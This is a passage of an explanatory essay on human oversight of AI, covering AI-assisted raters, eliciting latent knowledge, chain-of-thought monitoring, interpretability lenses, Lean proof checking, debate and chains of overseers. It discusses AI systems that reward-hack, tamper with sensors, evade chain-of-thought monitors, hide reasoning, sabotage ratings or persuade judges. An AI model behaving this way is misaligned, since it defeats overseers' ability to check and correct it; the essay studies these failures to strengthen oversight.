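In one of the insider-trading reports, for example, the agent tells its manager that it had received tips and considered them in its decision, so the answer key marks the report as honest. Three people judged it correctly without help. Three others saw arguments for both answers and all chose the wrong one, though with less confidence. On that dataset, when the model's top answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, raters who picked from the list chose correctly only 11% of the time. The other kind of help often left people little to do. On the questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

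This evidence has limits. The raters were members of the public, and experts in the subject may be harder to mislead. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. On two datasets, the model that gave the advice could not search the web, although the model whose errors they counted could. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the methods can't be compared fairly.

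The direction of the effect is still credible. Xu and colleagues showed raters a model's two most likely answers and found a gain of 17.4 points when the model was right, but no significant gain when it was wrong. But Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### Whether human judgement keeps its value as models improve

The opportunity for people to improve on an AI's accuracy can never exceed the AI's error rate. If a model is right 98% of the time, people can add at most two percentage points. Models are already this accurate on some tasks. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people. Xu and colleagues left that set out of their selection experiments because there was so little to gain.

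Two percentage points can still matter when the volume is large or one error is disastrous, but finding the errors becomes much harder. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, 98% of them right, and people perform as the unassisted committees did with Sonnet, so that they are right on 36.7% of the model's errors and wrong on 23.7% of its correct decisions. They could fix 734 of the 2,000 errors. But if their decisions always replaced the model's, they would also turn more than 23,000 correct decisions into wrong ones, about 32 for each error fixed. With Sonnet, the ratio was 1.2 to one. Human accuracy would not stay exactly the same on different decisions, but the better the model, the better the method for choosing between its decisions and people's must be before people can improve on it.

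The overlap in errors may also grow. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. And it will become harder to tell whether people still add anything, because counting either side's mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI approaches the level of the experts who supply them.

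They still give three reasons to keep people involved. People may retain abilities that AI lacks, or at least be harder to fool with the tricks that fool AI. People are the authority on what people want. And an AI judge might deliberately sabotage its own ratings, so it is unwise to rely on AI judges alone.

The first reason is a hope about future systems, and gaps in measured ability have closed quickly. The second is sound but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the task is to predict which of two AI replies a particular user preferred. Sonnet was right on 53.4% of the test questions, and committees of other people on 46.1%. Neither saw the earlier conversation, which may have affected the results. Still, the user was the authority on her own preference, and other people had no obvious advantage over the model in guessing it. The railway's passengers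 and staff can say whether they would accept a weekend closure, but that doesn't make the engineers better at estimating track wear.

The third reason applies even if people are usually less accurate than the AI. If the same training has made both an agent and its AI monitor tend to hide something, a human reviewer may be the only one who reports it. This depends on people reaching their own view, and the experiments with assistance suggest that they can stop doing so within a single session, long before any lasting loss of skill.

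The railway can protect some of it with little extra work. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's advice, though they have not tested this on their tasks. An engineer could read part of the wear model and write down her objections before she opens the twelve-page summary. If she later changes her mind, the railway will have both opinions and can find out over time which was right more often.

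## Whether people can follow how an AI system reasons

An engineer who studies the wear model before reading the summary can object only to what she can follow. Legibility is the degree to which people can follow the concepts and steps by which a system reached its output. It depends on whether the system uses concepts that people have, whether the reasoning it writes down reflects what produced the output, and whether researchers can read its internal states. These can vary separately, so a system might represent track wear much as an engineer does and still give her a false account of it, or it might report accurately on a quantity that nobody has a name for.

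### What a model has worked out and what it reports

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. A prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage the second model rates highest. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks perfect.

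To predict what the camera will show after the tampering, the model must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the model uses it but the camera doesn't show it. They consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and must hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

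Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates the prediction model's inferences into human terms. For example, if the model tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and reports that it is in a robber's bag. A human simulator instead predicts what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and reports that.

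Let *z* be the model's internal state and *x* what a person can see. The translator answers *T*(*z*) and the simulator answers *H*(*x*). People know the answer in every training case, so *T*(*z*) = *H*(*x*) and training does not favour either reporter. Their answers differ only where people would be fooled, which is where an overseer needs help. If people mislabel some training cases, training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

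The railway's engineers might ask their system whether a stretch of track is safe. A human simulator would give the answer an inspector would reach from the records. If a skipped inspection looked like a clean one in those records, the answer would be yes.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt they would be enough against very complex plans. They also don't want people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary but contain no more information about the diamond.

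These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unusual. Their arguments show that training on easy questions can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that real systems will become human simulators. The researchers think that translation may be the most natural way for a model to answer. However, the experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more correct suggests that training can favour answers that people will believe.

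An AI's concepts are harder to translate into human ones the more the two differ. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Learning to translate may be easier than learning to simulate the whole of a person's reasoning if the concepts nearly match, but harder if they don't.

### Whether AI systems share human concepts

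One reason to expect shared concepts is that the world may favour some over others. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed. A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but most of what matters about it from a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any mind that has to predict the gas but can't track every molecule has a reason to arrive at those quantities.

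There is also evidence that neural networks are becoming more alike. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as networks become more capable, even those trained separately on images and on text increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. But networks could become more alike without becoming more like people, and the growing overlap in models' mistakes would also be consistent with that.

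AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the system's internal representations and human chess concepts. The network had none of these concepts before training.

A study of chess also provides evidence against shared concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looked for six human concepts in a chess network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a position. A simple statistical test, called a probe, detected the concepts with 70–85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5 but only 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would be 50% accurate for a concept present in half the positions. The paper interprets the decline as a shift from human-like to alien thinking.

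That interpretation goes further than the evidence. A simple probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. The last layers must also turn an assessment of the position into a move, so "control of the centre" may disappear there because it is no longer needed.

Language models are more likely than AlphaZero to share our concepts because they learned from human writing. But developers now also train them heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, which rewards any concept that works, whether or not people would recognize it. The longer this training continues, the less the models' initial training on human writing guarantees that their concepts will match ours.

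### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a system uses unfamiliar concepts, people may be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts to four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The researchers first looked for signs that people could learn something new from AlphaZero. They ran 17,184 positions from its games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions covered by each set's activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The count is a rough proxy for the number of concepts in each set of games and doesn't measure how many concepts the two sets share.

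Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector *v*, a direction in the space of activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they took the line of play it preferred and a worse one that it had considered. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves along the better and worse lines, they searched for the vector that makes

‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

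The condition makes the vector represent something the better line has more of. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, removes irrelevant detail. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality in the condition is reversed.

Most of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving a vector's concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct them too well. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 vectors were left.

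The grandmasters were never told what these concepts were. They first solved puzzles built on them, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
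| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance by Black, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. This apparently wasteful detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. Each idea is familiar on its own, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

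This is encouraging, because people learned something from a superhuman system that even the researchers could not fully put into words. Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved partly because the study primed them to look for strange moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The filters also selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so we can't infer from the experiment how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

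It also counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but an overseer needs a different skill, which is recognising when a system is using a concept wrongly. If the railway's engineers learned to predict what the wear model would recommend, they might just learn to repeat its mistakes.

### Reasoning written in words

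A model's chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique but fragile opportunity for safety. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour before an action takes effect. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought while exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

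One reason to take the text seriously is the design of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through a token the model has written. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most 100 layers' worth of steps in sequence before it writes something. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain grows to about 100,000 steps, but that chain has to pass through the text. For sufficiently hard tasks, the chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory.

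Korbak and colleagues distinguish models that need to think out loud to do a task from models that merely tend to. The tendency gives much weaker protection, because a model could lose it and still do the task. Even when a model needs to think out loud, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. Other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. Chains of thought are therefore still well worth checking for incriminating reasoning, but finding none is poor evidence that a system is safe.

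The text could also become less informative as training changes. Models may drift away from readable English when developers reward only correct results. If developers reward chains of thought for looking acceptable, the text may reflect the model's decisions less well. This can also happen indirectly, for instance when people who rate answers can see the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that some training on the reasoning itself might make models safer, so a rule against it could sacrifice that benefit.

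*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking two properties of a model's chain of thought. "Legibility" is whether a person can follow the text, which is narrower than the legibility of the whole system. "Coverage" is whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Another language model assigns the scores, which makes frequent checks practical. However, a chain of thought could score well on both and still omit the real reason for a decision, if the reasoning it does contain would lead to the same answer.

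### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, Astra's system card defines this as a drop in how much the chain of thought reveals about misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease". Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had published research showing that reasoning models struggled to do this, which it took as a reassuring sign.

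In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests that included such instructions, and that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

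The drop in flags is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. If the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the improvement could come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less of its misbehaviour. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. But when a model's reasoning becomes less legible, evidence about its propensities becomes less reliable too. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

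The design of the network may weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. A 100-layer model that looped eight times, for example, could perform 800 steps in sequence between tokens, so more of its reasoning could stay out of the text. Safety experts told Fortune that looping didn't necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model reasoned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

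One model's results don't establish a trend over decades, but companies also have a commercial reason to move toward reasoning that never becomes text. It can make their systems faster or more capable, and the companies bear only part of the harm if outsiders can no longer follow that reasoning.

### People's accounts of their own motives

Human colleagues are not transparent either. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment they describe, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked.

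Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is obvious. A person explaining her motives therefore looks a little like the human simulator, because both give the answer an observer would find believable.

Later work supports part of this. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographed faces, then used a trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and those for real choices. In their review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn also conclude that much of the mind is inaccessible to introspection.

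Other psychologists were less pessimistic. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson on one side and Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon on the other. Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give while working on a task, when the relevant thoughts are still in mind, but were more sceptical of explanations that people construct afterwards.

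A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud during the task. On hard problems it shows the reasoning better than thinking aloud does, because the model needs the text to reach its answer, while a person can usually solve the problem in silence. An explanation that a model gives only after it has finished deserves about as much trust as the shoppers' explanations did.

People and AI systems both give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. Organisations have long coped with employees who misjudge their own motives, mainly by checking their work and learning their habits over many years. Engineers have had much less time to learn an AI system's habits, and a new model may have different ones. But they can investigate a model in ways that no employer could investigate an employee.

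### Reading internal states

Researchers can look for reasoning that a model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to find concepts that a language model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Suppose *h* is the vector of activations at layer *ℓ* for one token. A slight change to *h* would alter the final layer, and through it the words that the model is likely to produce now or later. The researchers measured this effect at many points in 1,000 texts and averaged the results:

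*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, same or later token)/∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, this token)

Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends, on average, to make the model output. Averaging is essential because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in one sentence.

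In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but as it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in code or an attempt to manipulate it through search results. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Sometimes the lens showed that a model had identified a test as fictional.

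Gurnee and colleagues call the space of these verbalizable concepts the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether language models have experiences. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still speak fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, where the work was done, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

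These results suggest that a good deal of a model's deliberate reasoning uses concepts that people have words for, even when the model doesn't write that reasoning out. This is reassuring for an overseer worried about alien concepts, but the lens is biased towards finding familiar ones because it describes every activation with tokens from the model's vocabulary. A concept that has no word would appear only as a group of loosely related words, or not at all. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, for example, might appear as "attack" and "pawn".

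The lens has other limits. In its basic form it misses concepts that take more than one token to express, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and most of the network's features lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete. It can show that a suspicious concept is present, but such a concept may also be present when the lens doesn't detect it.

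Researchers also used the link between speech and silent reasoning to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect, and it then behaved better even without interruptions. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement, which is strong evidence that the lens finds something that affects behaviour. The experiment also means training can change what the lens shows, so auditors should want some readings that developers have not used as a training target.

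### What repeatable inspection gives the overseer

Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of shoppers, because they could not show one shopper the stockings, erase her memory, and show them to her again in a different order. They could tell from the comparison that position influenced shoppers in general, but not whether it had decided any one shopper's choice. The railway's engineers can do the experiment on a single decision, because they can restart the system from the same context.

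The engineers could run the system 100 times with an inspection marked as missed and 100 times with the same inspection marked as clean. A missed inspection should make the system more likely to recommend an early repair. If it recommends an early repair in 41 of the first hundred runs and 40 of the second, it is probably treating the two cases alike. A hundred runs of each can reliably reveal a difference of 20 percentage points, but not one of five. Whatever the result, the engineers learn how the system treats missed inspections without asking it or interpreting its activations.

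Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every activation behind a decision, suppress a concept and see whether the decision changes. If Christiano and colleagues' prediction model were a real network, its developers could at least stage thousands of thefts and look for activations that appear only when someone tampers with the camera.

The main limitation of an experiment is that it tests only what someone thought to test. The engineers can vary the inspection records because they already suspect a problem there. Thirty details with two possible values each give more than a billion combinations, which is too many to test. An unfamiliar concept is harmful partly because it depends on combinations that people would not think to test.

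Recording the network's activations doesn't solve this either. A network with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer computes a million numbers for every token. At ten tokens a line, the railway's 40,000 lines of code would leave a record of 400 billion numbers, not counting the reasoning that led to the code. The engineers would still need tools such as the Jacobian lens to make sense of the record.

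The railway can repeat runs of a model that it rents, but usually only the developer can record the model's activations. Long jobs are harder to repeat than single decisions, because the month's work depended on files, tests and live data that changed along the way. A system that detects a test may also behave differently during it.

For now, overseers of language models probably gain more from being able to inspect a model repeatedly than they lose from its unfamiliar concepts, provided they have access to the weights and a specific question to ask. These models still do much of their deliberate reasoning with concepts that people can name, and an overseer can check whether a suspected factor influenced a decision far more directly than with a person. The advantage is smaller for a customer without the weights, although repeated runs alone are better evidence than a colleague's explanation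 of his motives.

Over decades, AI reasoning may become harder to follow. People should still be able to copy a model and repeat its runs, but models may use fewer human concepts as training relies less on human text and more on results. In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a result they don't follow because a program has checked the proof. For track wear, by contrast, they would need ways to discover unfamiliar concepts, as Schut and colleagues did, and then to find where those concepts fail, which the grandmasters never had to do.

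The railway can protect part of this advantage without any new science. Its contract could require the supplier to keep the exact version of the model and the full context of every job for as long as the track is in use. If a wear estimate proves wrong ten years later, engineers could then rerun the original decision and look for the cause.

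## Judging work and arguments beyond the overseer's own ability

The engineers may be able to rerun a decision in ten years, but they have to approve or refuse the package now, and it contains statistics that none of them could have produced. Many plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that people can judge work they couldn't have produced, because checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is a correct answer.

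### When checking is easier than producing

Applying that example to the oversight of AI takes four premises:

1. Somebody can state what a correct result is, precisely enough to test for it.
2. Testing takes much less skill and time than producing the result, and it finishes while people can still act on the outcome.
3. A result that passes the test is good in the sense the overseer cares about.
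4. The producer can pass only by doing good work, and not by influencing the test or the person who applies it.

All four hold for the factors of 8,633. They hold less well for most of the work that people might give to an AI system:

| Task | Exact standard? | Quick check? | Does a pass mean good work? | Is the verdict safe from the producer's influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | If the formal statement is right | Yes |
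| Code with tests | In part | Yes | Only for the cases tested | If someone else controls the tests |
| Research advice | Rarely | Rarely | Uncertain | No |
| Long-term policy | No | No | Uncertain | No |

An overseer who can't read code can still tell from a failed test that the code has a fault, but a passed test shows only that the code works in the case tested. A pass is even weaker evidence if the system wrote its own tests, because it may repeat its mistakes in them. For example, a system that treated missed inspections as inspections that found no problems when it wrote a model of wear would probably do the same when it wrote the tests.

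Research advice is harder to check. Suppose the system recommends that the railway spend two years developing acoustic sensors instead of better cameras. The engineers can check its arithmetic and references in an afternoon, but they would have to run both projects to test the recommendation. With long-term policy, such as whether to close rural lines over the next thirty years, people also disagree about what a good outcome would be. The results arrive after the people who made the decision have retired, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Readers today can judge little more than whether the case for closure is convincing.

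### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the most favourable case. OpenAI provided a large test of it on 6 October 2026 by publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, while a specialist can easily spend weeks on one difficult paper.

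OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether anyone understands it. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), roughly 42% of the main results have Lean versions.

Translating an argument into Lean takes far more work than having Lean check it, but it can take less than finding the argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures for its earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The model spent about 88 hours developing the solution, then 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

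Somebody has to read the proof of any result that has no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would not have accepted a proof that relied on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and said an internal audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

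More errors are likely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks that some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding those errors may be slow, because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem.

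OpenAI observed in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness in such specialised work is hard to establish without expert review. It described helping to formalise the proofs in Lean in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. But it presented the October manuscripts as raw research data, which left much of the checking to other people.

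The amount of work needed to check a long proof depends heavily on the method. In late October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. If the proof were written in Lean, software could check it, and the committee would mostly need to confirm that the formal statement matches what physicists mean.

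### What Lean does not check

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement someone has written. Suppose a railway wants proof that its signalling software never lets a train into an occupied section of track. If the formal definition of "occupied" covers only sections with a working sensor, two trains can still collide in a section without one, even though the proof is correct.

Such mistakes are fairly common. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 machine-translated items from 20 papers with the originals and found 21 that did not match, although Lean had accepted the proofs of all 21. People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 formal statements that people had written and reviewed by hand. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper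 had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

Even so, formalisation greatly reduces what people have to check. A statement and its definitions may fill a few pages when the proof fills a thousand. People can also check the statement before a proof exists. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which two reviewers other than the author approve each statement before anyone writes the Lean proof, and a digital fingerprint reveals any later change to the statement. This stops a system from replacing a hard theorem with an easier one. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) ranks a changed statement as worse than a missing proof, because readers would think their original question had been answered.

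AI systems can help compare mathematical papers with Lean code, but asking the same system several times adds little. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), two models matched 98 items from papers to Lean code, and repeated runs of the same model agreed on 96 or 97 of them, including items the model got wrong.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether the proof written in ordinary language is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

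The researchers found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

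They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to a program that must handle every possible text, and it doesn't stop two mathematicians from settling what one ambiguous sentence means. The mismatch itself matters more for oversight. The railway could safely rely on a theorem about its signals that nobody at the company can follow, but the check would not cover the explanation the system wrote for the engineers.

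### Debate and criticism

Most of the railway's package can't be reduced to a theorem, so the engineers need help with informal judgement. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one form of help. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. For example, if one system argued that the wear model was safe, the other could point to the line that treats missed inspections as clean. The engineers might never have found that line among 40,000, but they could read it in a minute. AI critique is a simpler method, in which a single system lists the faults it finds.

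Both methods assume that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. The audits of the 50 formal statements fit this assumption well, since the researchers had missed the mistakes but could confirm them once AI systems pointed them out.

Early experiments on debate with human judges were encouraging. The judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read, while debaters who had read it could quote from it. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

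More recent evidence is less favourable. Shi and colleagues' raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes when they saw short arguments for several answers. No side replied to another's arguments, so this was not a debate. The raters also had nothing like the quotations that gave judges something definite to check in the earlier experiments. This may explain much of the difference in results, although no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

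Debate can also fail if the two systems cooperate to deceive the judge, or if one side of a question is easier to argue whether or not it is true. An honest debater may be sure that a conclusion is false without being able to say which of 500 plausible steps is wrong.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success depends on the capability gap, with language models as both judges and debaters. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* at a particular task and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of success is:

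*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. The researchers rated each model's general ability separately, using a public leaderboard. They assumed that skill at the task rises in a straight line with general ability, except where a model is too weak to do the task at all or so strong that more ability no longer helps.

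In the main debate experiment, judges improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is promising because it suggests that better judges could keep up with better debaters. But a judge 400 points below the debaters in general ability had an estimated success rate of only 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. We can't apply that figure to the railway's engineers, because none of the judges were human and the engineers can inspect the track. It does show that even a well-designed debate can barely help a judge whose ability is too far below the debaters'.

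### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too wide for one step, people might cross it in several. A trusted model would oversee a somewhat stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance that every step succeeds.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task, both for overseers and for the systems they oversee (equal slopes). The final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability (the general gap), but the two are equally skilled at the task (a domain gap of zero). The task therefore favours overseers, who would lead a system of equal general ability by 400 points.

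With *n* equal steps, each system is 400/*n* points ahead of its overseer in general ability. That reduces the overseer's lead at the task to 400 − 400/*n*. Every step has the same chance of success and all of them must succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is:

*P*(*n*) = [1/(1 + 10^(−(1 − 1/*n*)))]ⁿ

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
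|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

A second step helps because it raises the overseer's chance of success at each step from 50% to 76%, enough to make up for having to succeed twice. After that, shortening the steps raises this chance less and less. Even against a system of equal general ability, the overseer succeeds only 91% of the time, so no step can do better than that, and each extra step adds another opportunity to fail.

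Making the overseer's task easier helps much more than lengthening the chain. If the overseer's lead at equal general ability were 800 points instead of 400, a single step would succeed 91% of the time, and the best chain, which has two steps, 94%. Developers who rely on a chain should put most of their effort into giving each overseer an advantage, for instance by making the stronger system show its work in an easily checked form. A helper that makes the same errors as the system it oversees would do worse than these ratings suggest.

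### Persuading the judge

The judge's errors so far have come from not knowing enough, but a system can also influence the judge directly, which violates the fourth premise. For example, it could persuade a manager to approve a bad thirty-year plan, though persuasion can't make Lean accept a bad proof.

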